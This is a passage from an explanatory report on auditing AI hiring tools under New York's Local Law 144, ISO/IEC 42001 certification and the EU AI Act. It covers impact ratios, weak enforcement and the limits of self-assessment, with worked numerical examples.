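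Some of the 95% of employers without a report may have been complying with the law. An employer may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or posted them where nobody could find them. Outsiders can't tell the lawful reasons from the unlawful ones, so a missing report is evidence of neither compliance nor breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

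Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers such as restaurants or warehouses. The search also missed notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, the study is good evidence that the reports are hard to find. The students often failed to locate a notice or report after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports were what the law requires.

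Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and point out that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff bring one. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed a report containing ratios below 0.8, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

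If employers mostly publish good results, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Neither source establishes how common failing tools are, because the reports are a self-selected sample and the auditors were speaking from experience.

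### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) carried out a much larger search in *Auditing the Audits*. Between July 2023 and early November 2024, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some vendors that had posted audits of their own tools. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

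| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share | What the rules say |
|---|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits | Allowed |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits | Impossible if the auditor follows the definition |
| Sex or race missing for some applicants | 83% of audits | Allowed, but the summary must give the number |
| No identifiable date of first use | 86% of audits | The employer must publish it |
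| No identifiable job or position | 62% of audits | Not required |
| Test data instead of historical data | 16% of reports | Allowed if historical data is insufficient |

The 53% is much higher than the rate Wright and colleagues found, nine low ratios out of 386, partly because it is a share of audits rather than of ratios. One low ratio among 23 is enough to put an audit in the 53%. If low ratios occurred at random at Wright and colleagues' rate, about four in ten full audits would contain at least one. The later sample was also larger and may have included worse tools.

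All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of white applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern, as would be expected if some of the low ratios came from very small groups.

Ratios above 1 occur when an auditor divides by the rate of a group other than the one with the highest rate. Most appeared in audits by DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes led to a different comparison group. Another auditor ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group, but still reported their ratios. Two audits can therefore report different ratios for the same results, even though the city's rules specify the formula.

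The test data varied even more. At least one audit used randomly generated scores. Such scores differ between groups only by chance, so the resulting ratios don't measure how the tool treats anyone. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

Readers usually could not tell how much of the historical data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, contained some identical results. Gerchick and colleagues think these probably came from the same analyses. The rules permit pooling data from several employers, so this may be lawful, but an applicant to JetBlue learns little from figures that may mostly describe applicants to Burlington, a clothing retailer.

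### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Applicants can usually decline to state their sex or race, and the auditor then leaves them out of the calculation. DCWP does not let auditors infer the missing information, for example by guessing sex from first names. Some audits lacked the information for far more applicants than they included.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change the result. Let *a*app be the number of applicants known to belong to group *a*, *a*sel the number of those whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belong to group *a*, its true selection rate SR lies between two limits:

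*a*sel ÷ (*a*app + *x*) ≤ SR ≤ (*a*sel + *x*) ÷ (*a*app + *x*)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's reported impact ratio is 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. Now add 50 applicants of unknown sex and assume that all of them are women:

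lowest rate: 40 ÷ 150 = 0.267, and 0.267 ÷ 0.5 = 0.53

highest rate: 90 ÷ 150 = 0.6, and 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2

The women's true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At the top of that range, women would be the most selected group, so under the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83.

On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. The assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, because the missing applicants will rarely all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.64 and 1.04 if the men's rate stayed at 0.5.

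An auditor could narrow it further with little extra work, because the employer's records show how many of the 50 unknown applicants the tool selected, though not which of them were women. If the tool selected 20 of them and all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 60 ÷ 150 = 0.4 and the ratio would remain 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the selection rate of applicants with missing data, but the city requires them to report only the number of such applicants.

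The rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, because one selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In one of the city's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio is 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. But the cut-off depends on a group's share of the data rather than its size. An auditor may leave out a group of 1,900 people in a sample of 100,000, but has to report ratios for groups of four people in the "culture fit" example, because four is more than 2% of 168.

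In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) want the city to abolish the exclusion of small groups. They work for Eticas, which sells auditing software. They point out that Native Americans and Pacific Islanders each make up far less than 2% of New York's population, so auditors can routinely exclude them. A minimum number of people would be a better test than a percentage. The summary must still give an excluded group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves if the auditor follows the rules.

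### Whether hiring has become fairer

The law's supporters expected publicity to change hiring because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would demand better ones from vendors. The research shows that little of the information applicants would need reaches them. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the research can't show whether hiring has become more or less fair.

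Testing the law's effect would require selection rates from before and after it came into force, preferably for employers inside and outside the city. No published audits date from before then, and later ones come only from employers that chose to publish. Gerchick and colleagues had 25 reports from 2023 but found 2024 successors for only 13. Some of the successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier reports, and reports often didn't state whether the tool had changed. Employers and auditors also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, removing the earlier results needed for a comparison.

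An impact ratio also covers only the tool's results. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino explain, it can show who received a high ranking but not who got an offer or accepted one. Applicants ranked by a fairer tool could still face biased interviews. The employer that stopped using automated tools in New York did so because of the law, but its applicants may be no better off, since nobody has to publish selection rates for human recruiters.

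### One problem found, or seventeen

Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer never disclosed it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

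The clearest evidence comes from 32 companies that both DCWP and the state auditors examined. DCWP found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. Some of these instances may involve the same company, and they are not proven breaches, since an employer may argue that its tool is exempt. Still, the difference is too large to explain by a few borderline cases, and it suggests that DCWP was missing signs that the state auditors could see.

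DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which would gain business from stricter enforcement. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invited complaints but listed no penalties or cases.

### The impact ratio and the law on discrimination

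Even a complete and honest audit would measure only differences in outcomes between groups. During the consultation, the commenter who had asked about the 10% tool also objected that the audit treats any such difference as bias. Groups may differ in relevant qualifications, such as how many of their members hold a licence the job requires. Equal selection rates can also hide careless choices within one group, as in the earlier lending example.

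Galdon Clavell and González Sendino make the main defence of the impact ratio, which is that an auditor can calculate it without outcome labels (in hiring, records of who turned out to be good at the job). They also make much of the case against it, arguing that the ratio is misleading as the only measure of fairness. They would add tests for proxies, such as a language requirement that stands in for ethnicity.

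The impact ratio also depends on which outcome counts as selection. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of a tool that detects plagiarism in job tests, where being "selected" is bad for the applicant. Suppose such a tool flags 10% of women and 5% of men. Women are the most selected group, so their impact ratio is 1 and the men's is 0.5, which wrongly suggests that men are at a serious disadvantage. If the auditor instead counts the people who were not flagged, the rates are 90% and 95%, and the women's ratio is 0.95, which suggests hardly any problem.

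People who read these audits tend to compare the ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, although the law does not mention that figure. Nine of the 17 people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described the rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object to treating the rule as the law. Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if the discrimination was unintentional. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

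A court first has to decide whom to compare. In a dispute about hiring firefighters for Brooklyn, the relevant population might be Brooklyn's or the whole city's, and the choice can determine the outcome. The court then looks for a statistically significant difference, which it gives more weight than the four-fifths rule. If it finds one, the employer can still argue that the practice serves a business need, and the parties may dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

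The impact ratio and a significance test can easily disagree. If a tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the impact ratio is a comfortable 0.9, but a gap that size would almost never arise by chance. If it selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but picking eight of the 20 applicants at random would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. A published audit usually contains the numbers needed to run a significance test, which makes it more useful to a lawyer than the impact ratios alone would be.

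Watkins and colleagues also criticise fairness software that labels a simplified version of the rule "disparate impact". Some of it compares each group with the majority, whereas the original rule and New York's formula use the group with the highest rate. Because the city defines the ratio in its own rules, the audits could continue unchanged if the federal government rescinds the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

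### The criterion audit

Some practising auditors think that calculating ratios is not enough to count as an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial audits. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard, using criteria specific enough that each has a clear answer. The criteria are public, the auditors are trained and accredited, and at least part of the result is published. Lam and colleagues consider a verdict essential because without one, the people who rely on an audit do not know what to do with it.

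For Local Law 144 they favour indirect verification. The employer or vendor tests the tool and submits its results, policies and records, and the auditor judges whether that work was good enough. This costs less when a company already has its own audit team. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may not be able to judge them impartially, but they concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino worry about auditors' reliance on data from the companies they audit, and suggest that regulators run full tests on a small random sample of systems. The two proposals would work well together, since the threat of a random test gives companies a reason to report their data honestly.

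A criterion audit could catch problems that the city's formula misses. For example, an auditor might refuse to accept random scores as test data or ask why half the applicants have no recorded sex. But applicants may well take a "pass" to mean that the tool is fair, when it can mean only that the company did the required work properly, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

There is already some evidence of this problem. Gerchick and colleagues criticise an auditor for declaring that tools had "passed" when the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants was missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The audits they cite are by BABL AI, the firm where Lam and colleagues developed the criterion audit. The firm may have failed other tools, since a client could keep a failing report private. Its clients also pay it, which Lam and colleagues accept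 if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

Gerchick and colleagues nevertheless want auditors to reach a verdict, provided they publish the guidelines behind it. They would also require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool, and require the agency to keep all audits in one public place. This would make reports much easier to find and compare. But an employer could still avoid registering by deciding its tool is exempt, unless the city also widened the definition of a covered tool or checked how employers apply it.

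## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas New York's audits measure only the results of a hiring tool. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it develops, sells or uses. An organisation receives a certificate if an independent certifier finds that it meets these requirements. The standard sets no limit on how unequally a model may treat different groups. The organisation chooses any such limit itself, and its managers can accept the remaining risk if a model exceeds it.

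### What the organisation has to do

The requirements in ISO (2023) apply to organisations of any size and type. They follow the same clause structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its management system to AI.

The organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover. Top management then assigns responsibilities and adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the system. The organisation also sets AI objectives that fit the policy. ISO defines an objective as a "result to be achieved".

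Most of the planning concerns risk:

1. The organisation writes risk criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It assesses what each risk could do to the organisation, to individuals and to society, and how likely this is. It then compares the result with its criteria.
3. It assesses the potential consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and societies, including the consequences of foreseeable misuse.
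4. It chooses controls, which are measures that keep a risk at its current level or change it, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A of the standard.
5. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or leaving out each one.
6. Designated managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

Annex A has 38 controls under nine headings, according to RiskProfs, a risk management website. They cover subjects such as impact assessment, data, transparency and supplier relations. An organisation can leave out a control if, for instance, its risk assessment found the control unnecessary and no outside rule requires it. It can also design its own controls. ISO warns in a note that a control may not have the intended effect.

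Once the system is running, the organisation has to monitor and measure its performance, carry out internal audits and hold management reviews. Corrective action for a nonconformity, which is a failure to fulfil a requirement, means removing the cause so that the failure does not recur.

An assessor can easily check whether an organisation has risk criteria, an impact assessment and a signed plan. It is much harder to judge whether the criteria are strict enough, because ISO leaves their content to the organisation.

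### The certification cycle

NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, also certifies organisations and describes the usual certification cycle. In stage 1, auditors review the organisation's documents, the scope of its management system, management's commitment and the initial design of controls. In stage 2, they examine whether the organisation has put the system into practice and whether it works. If NSAI grants the certificate, it typically carries out a surveillance audit every year and a full recertification after three years.

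The length of the audit depends first on how many employees work on AI. NSAI then adjusts it for factors such as how complex the systems are, sensitive uses and reliance on other companies. A firm with ten employees whose model screens a million applicants would start from a short audit, but the adjustment for sensitive uses should lengthen it.

Auditors may have few working practices to examine in stage 2. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a new company may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show evidence of suitable procedures, policies and governance structures. The first surveillance audit would then be the first real opportunity to check whether the company puts them into practice.

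### Fairness at a firm that sells hiring software

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and its policy promises to treat them fairly. It sets an objective that women's impact ratio will be at least 0.8 in every quarterly test. It could instead have set an objective that every model has a bias review before release, which it could meet whatever the reviews found.

In its risk assessment, the firm records that its model, like the tool in the IEEE example, penalises employment gaps and so could disadvantage women. It rates the harm as serious and the likelihood as high, so under its own criteria the risk is unacceptable without treatment.

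The firm requires an analyst to compare selection rates for men and women every quarter and before each release. If the ratio is below 0.8, a named manager must investigate and decide what to do. The firm lists this control in its statement of applicability and explains that it addresses the risk from employment gaps.

The auditor can't read every record and so takes a sample, perhaps the test reports for two quarters and the approval of one release. The auditor might check the dates and signatures, ask the analyst how the test works, and trace what happened after a low result. ISO publishes no worked example of this kind, but its definitions suggest the following outcomes:

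| What the auditor finds | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A quarterly report is missing, and nobody can show that the test took place | Nonconformity, because the firm did not carry out its own control |
| The ratio was 0.7, and nobody reacted | Nonconformity, for the same reason |
| The ratio was 0.7, and the firm investigated and began retraining the model | No nonconformity, because the firm followed its procedure |
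| The ratio was 0.7, and managers accepted the remaining risk in writing | No nonconformity, unless this breaks the firm's own criteria or a legal duty |
| The firm never tested for differences by ethnicity, because it had rated that risk as low and recorded why | No nonconformity, if the auditor accepts the reason |

A firm with a ratio of 0.7 therefore risks its certificate only if it mishandles the result. This is still stricter than New York's law, which lets an employer publish the same ratio and do nothing about it.

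Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that Dynascale, a group that sells AI and workforce-management software, obtained its certificate with no nonconformities. This means that the auditors found no unmet requirement in the evidence they examined, but it doesn't show whether they checked for equal results for men and women, or found them.

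### How a certified firm can have an unfair model

The firm in the example could meet its objective even if one of its models did badly. ISO lets an organisation consider its AI systems in groups when it determines risks and opportunities. Suppose the firm sells one model for warehouse jobs and another for engineering jobs, and applies its objective of 0.8 to both together:

| Model | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
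|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 400 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Engineering jobs | 60 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 460 of 1,200 | 416 of 1,200 | 0.90 |

The combined ratio is well above 0.8 because most applicants want warehouse jobs. A woman who applies for an engineering job is still only 60% as likely as a man to be selected. A good auditor might ask why the firm grouped two such different uses, but the standard does not require a separate limit for each.

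The firm might also have no fairness objective. An annex to Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists possible objectives, including privacy, safety and transparency, but the annex is only informative (non-binding). ISO asks organisations to identify risks that help or hinder their own objectives, so a firm that aims only for speed and accuracy could overlook unequal treatment in its risk assessment.

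The impact assessment provides some protection against this, because it has to cover consequences for individuals and groups whatever the firm's objectives. It might well reveal that the engineering model disadvantages women. But ISO does not specify any finding that would prevent the firm from selling the model, so the managers who set the risk criteria still decide whether to sell it.

### The case for certifying process

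One argument for management-system certification is that AI systems change. A certificate for version 3 of a ranking model is not reliable evidence about version 4, which the firm may release a month later. ISO gives systems that keep learning during use as one reason for managing AI differently from older software. If the firm's process includes testing every new version, it can detect changes that an annual product test would miss.

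A process standard can also apply to very different organisations. No fairness measure suits a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency equally well, but each of them can name a responsible person, assess risks and act on complaints. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) presents this as the purpose of the standard, and contrasts the standard's attention to policy, roles and risk controls with the assessment of a single tool. Sartoretto works for the Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certifiers.

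Auditing the organisation can also help fix weaknesses that affect many products. If a supplier's development team can ignore bad test results, for example, all fifty of its models may suffer. An auditor who reports this could help improve every model, whereas a product assessor might only see one of them.

These are good reasons to check processes, but not to check only processes. The firm could test every version of its model on schedule against a limit of 0.65 and approve them all. The argument about changing models also holds only if the firm's procedures affect its decisions. The evidence on whether they do comes mainly from older management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment.

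The two approaches can be combined. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers (ISO, 2025), allows a product certification scheme to use an organisation's management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests. For the hiring firm, an assessor could rely on the certificate for matters such as governance and staff training, then measure the engineering model's selection rates directly.

### The documents on impact assessment and bias

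ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements that an AI firm must meet for certification. Other ISO documents help firms meet them or set out how certifiers should work, but firms do not have to follow the ones on impact assessment and bias.

ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) is guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals and societies. It covers when to do an assessment, who should be responsible, how to set thresholds for sensitive uses, and how to document benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse, and it includes a template. The hiring firm could use it to structure its assessment of the engineering model, but a certifier cannot certify the firm against it, because ISO describes it as guidance rather than requirements.

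ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report by ISO (2021), is the oldest of the documents on bias. It describes sources of unwanted bias and ways to measure it, including demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in the report. Smith, a delegate to the committees that write AI standards, says they define bias as a systematic difference in how certain objects, people or groups are treated compared with others. The report is a reference work, and a firm can't be certified against it.

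ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification by ISO (2024), is more demanding. It covers models that sort cases into classes or predict numbers, so it could apply to a ranking tool but was not written for chatbots. An organisation that follows it has to

- identify the people whom bias could affect, and document the risks to them,
- use representative test data,
- set testable acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system, and justify them,
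- tell relevant stakeholders if the system is more often correct for some groups than for others, and explain the difference.

Suppose the hiring firm decides in advance that its tool may wrongly reject at most 20% of suitable applicants in any group. In a test, the tool wrongly rejects 12% of suitable men and 19% of suitable women. It passes, but the firm has to disclose and explain the gap of seven percentage points. Under ISO/IEC 42001 alone, the firm could keep the result in its files without disclosing it.

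The organisation still chooses the 20% limit. The duty to disclose covers differences in accuracy, not selection rates, so it would not apply if the tool were equally accurate for men and women but selected far fewer women.

TS 12791 contains mandatory requirements, so an assessor could in principle check a firm against it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that anyone has done so. ISO/IEC 42001 came out almost a year before TS 12791, and the only other document it makes compulsory is a vocabulary of AI terms. A buyer who wants the stronger commitments on bias could write TS 12791 into the contract.

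### Who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers rather than AI firms, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess the certifiers. It builds on the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, according to ISO's (2025) introductory page.

Each auditor needs at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need experience of management-system audits and at least 24 hours of training. The audit team must collectively know about bias, and ISO lists TR 24027 and ISO/IEC 42005 among the documents the team should be familiar with. Firms do not have to follow this guidance, but it can still influence an audit because auditors have learned from it what to ask.

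An audit team leader would normally have taken part in three audits under ISO/IEC 42001. During a transition period until 2027, three information security audits are enough. This is understandable because few auditors have experience with a new standard. But checking passwords and access rights does not prepare them particularly well to question a fairness test.

The independence rules for certifiers are stricter than those IEEE describes for CertifAIEd, whose experts collaborate with the applicant. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. It may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions.

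The certifier must also ask before the audit whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot adequately assess the management system without it, the audit cannot go ahead until the client provides access. This gives the auditor more leverage than New York's law does, but the auditor needs only enough access to judge the management system, which may be much less than testing the model would take.

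### How to read a certificate

The scope is the most important part of the certificate. AIQI Consortium notes that the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one. The hiring firm could certify the department that builds the warehouse model, leave out the one that builds the engineering model, and still truthfully display the standard's name on its website.

A certificate's scope can also list particular services. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced a certificate covering four: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later, it reported that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. A customer using another AWS AI service can't assume that the audit covered it.

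ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. Buyers should ask for that statement, because it shows which controls the firm left out and why. The firm may refuse, because ISO requires it to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". For the hiring firm, a buyer would want to see whether any control involves testing outcomes by sex and ethnicity, and then ask for the test results.

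The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, but marketing can easily give a different impression. G-P (2026), a company that helps businesses employ people abroad, announced that its certificate reinforced its commitment to "secure, compliant, and responsible AI-driven global hiring solutions". A hurried reader could take this statement of commitment as a finding about the company's hiring software.

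Some certificates that mention ISO/IEC 42001 are for people, such as those that TRECCERT offers, and do not cover the holder's employer.

To check whether a certificate is genuine, a buyer can search CertSearch, the database of accredited certificates created by IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies. However, a genuine certificate may not be listed. *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, by Germany's accreditation body DAkkS, says that certifiers in Germany do not have to use the database and that publishing certificate data in it may even breach accreditation law. The buyer may therefore have to ask the certifier directly, and then confirm with the accreditation body that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

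In Europe, buyers may also see the standard under the name EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, because the European standards body CEN approved ISO's (2023) text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. That approval alone does not make it a harmonised standard that gives a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. European committees have been preparing a separate standard on quality management for that purpose.

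### How many organisations have a certificate

The best source on uptake is the ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates. The 2025 edition was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) by Global ACI, which took over IAF's functions in January 2026. The survey counted more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers on 31 December 2025, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001. The number for AI management has to come from the survey's separate count for ISO/IEC 42001.

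ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is a useful comparison because it is also used to certify how organisations manage a technical risk. The previous survey counted 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, according to *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the data by the certifier GlobalSTD. ISO/IEC 42001 is unlikely to have come close to that number two years after publication.

The survey covers only certificates from accredited certifiers, so companies certified by unaccredited bodies would not appear in it. In many places, accreditation bodies were still approving certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The Standards Council of Canada announced its first, MHM Advisory, in September 2025. In March 2026, BSI (2026), the British standards body, added American accreditation to the British and Dutch accreditations it already had. ANAB, the American accreditation body, lists an application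 from a Taiwanese certifier dated November 2025.

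## The European Union's AI Act: standards that carry legal weight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to look for bias and deal with it. If a provider follows certain European standards, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements those standards cover. Neither the Act nor any finished standard limits how unequal a system's results may be. The standard on bias is still a draft. The rules for hiring tools will not apply until December 2027, and the firms that make these tools will then assess their own compliance.

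### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, the EU has written many of its product laws in two layers. Legislators set "essential requirements", and standards bodies work out the technical details. The AI Act follows this model:

1. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems.
2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write standards on those requirements.
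3. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes drafts and puts them out for public comment.
4. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. A provider that follows the cited standard then benefits from the presumption of conformity.

The European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman that a standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect under the Act until it is cited. Providers may still ignore a cited standard and show compliance another way, but they then take on the work and risk of defending their own method.

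The presumption of conformity covers only the parts of the Act that a standard addresses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) therefore requires each standard to include an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any gaps. The presumption also has no effect on equality law, so a rejected job applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination, whatever standards the hiring tool's provider followed.

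### What Article 10 asks about bias

Article 10, which concerns data, is the main provision on bias. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health or safety, damage their fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

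These phrases leave most of the decisions to the provider. A firm that sells hiring software has to decide whether its data should represent everyone who applies for a job, everyone qualified for it or the whole working population. Article 10 names no fairness measure, so the firm has to choose one and decide how large a gap calls for action. Equality law determines which gaps are prohibited, but it contains no figure either. Agarwal and Nene similarly complain that laws of this kind may require a fairness assessment without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools.

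Article 10 is also mostly about data, although a model can treat groups unequally because of its design. Other articles partly fill this gap by requiring providers to manage risks to fundamental rights and to describe in their technical documentation how they measured "potentially discriminatory impacts".

The Commission's request to the standards bodies adds little. It covers ten areas, and its two sentences on data ask for specifications that cover everything in Article 10. The Commission accepts that standards can't always cover every use of AI, and asks for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. A bias standard on those terms could list several fairness measures and let the provider pick one, much as IEEE's criteria let applicants set their own limits.

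The Act does remove one practical obstacle. To test for bias by ethnicity, a firm needs data on people's ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a and extended it. Providers of high-risk systems may use the data if other data, such as synthetic records, would not be adequate. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Employers that use a hiring tool may now do the same where strictly necessary, but Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. Someone still has to collect the data, which is often missing in New York's audits.

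### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment. The two main routes are internal control, in which the provider checks its own work, and assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation and can issue a certificate.

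Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. All of these except biometrics go through internal control. The Omnibus confirms that, within Annex III, notified bodies currently assess only biometric systems. Even a provider of biometric systems may choose internal control if it has fully applied cited standards that cover the requirements. Once those standards exist, outside assessors might review very few Annex III systems.

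For AI in products such as medical devices, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, which may involve a notified body. Some of these laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess itself. A manufacturer whose product contains AI may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

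Relying on internal control is practical because outside assessment of every hiring tool would need many competent assessors, and the EU already gives the slow creation of national assessment systems as one reason for postponing the rules. But internal control is a self-assessment, so a CE mark on a hiring tool is only the provider's declaration that the tool complies with EU law, although many buyers will probably mistake it for a certificate.

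### A hiring tool on its way to the CE mark

Take the firm from the ISO/IEC 42001 example, whose engineering model selects 30% of men and 18% of women, an impact ratio of 0.6. To sell the model in the EU once the rules apply, the firm would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Classify the system.** Annex III covers tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some tools that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but not tools that profile people, as this one does.
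2. **Set up quality management.** The firm assigns responsibilities and writes procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring after sale.
3. **Manage risks and examine the data.** The firm retrains the model without its penalty for employment gaps, and the ratio rises to 0.75.
4. **Meet the other requirements.** These cover logging, instructions for employers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
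5. **Write the technical documentation.** It includes the test results and the measures of discriminatory impact.
6. **Carry out internal control.** The firm verifies that its quality management meets the Act, that the documentation shows a compliant system, and that it actually developed the model as documented.
7. **Declare and register.** The firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the system in a public EU database.

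The firm must keep monitoring the model after sale and repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

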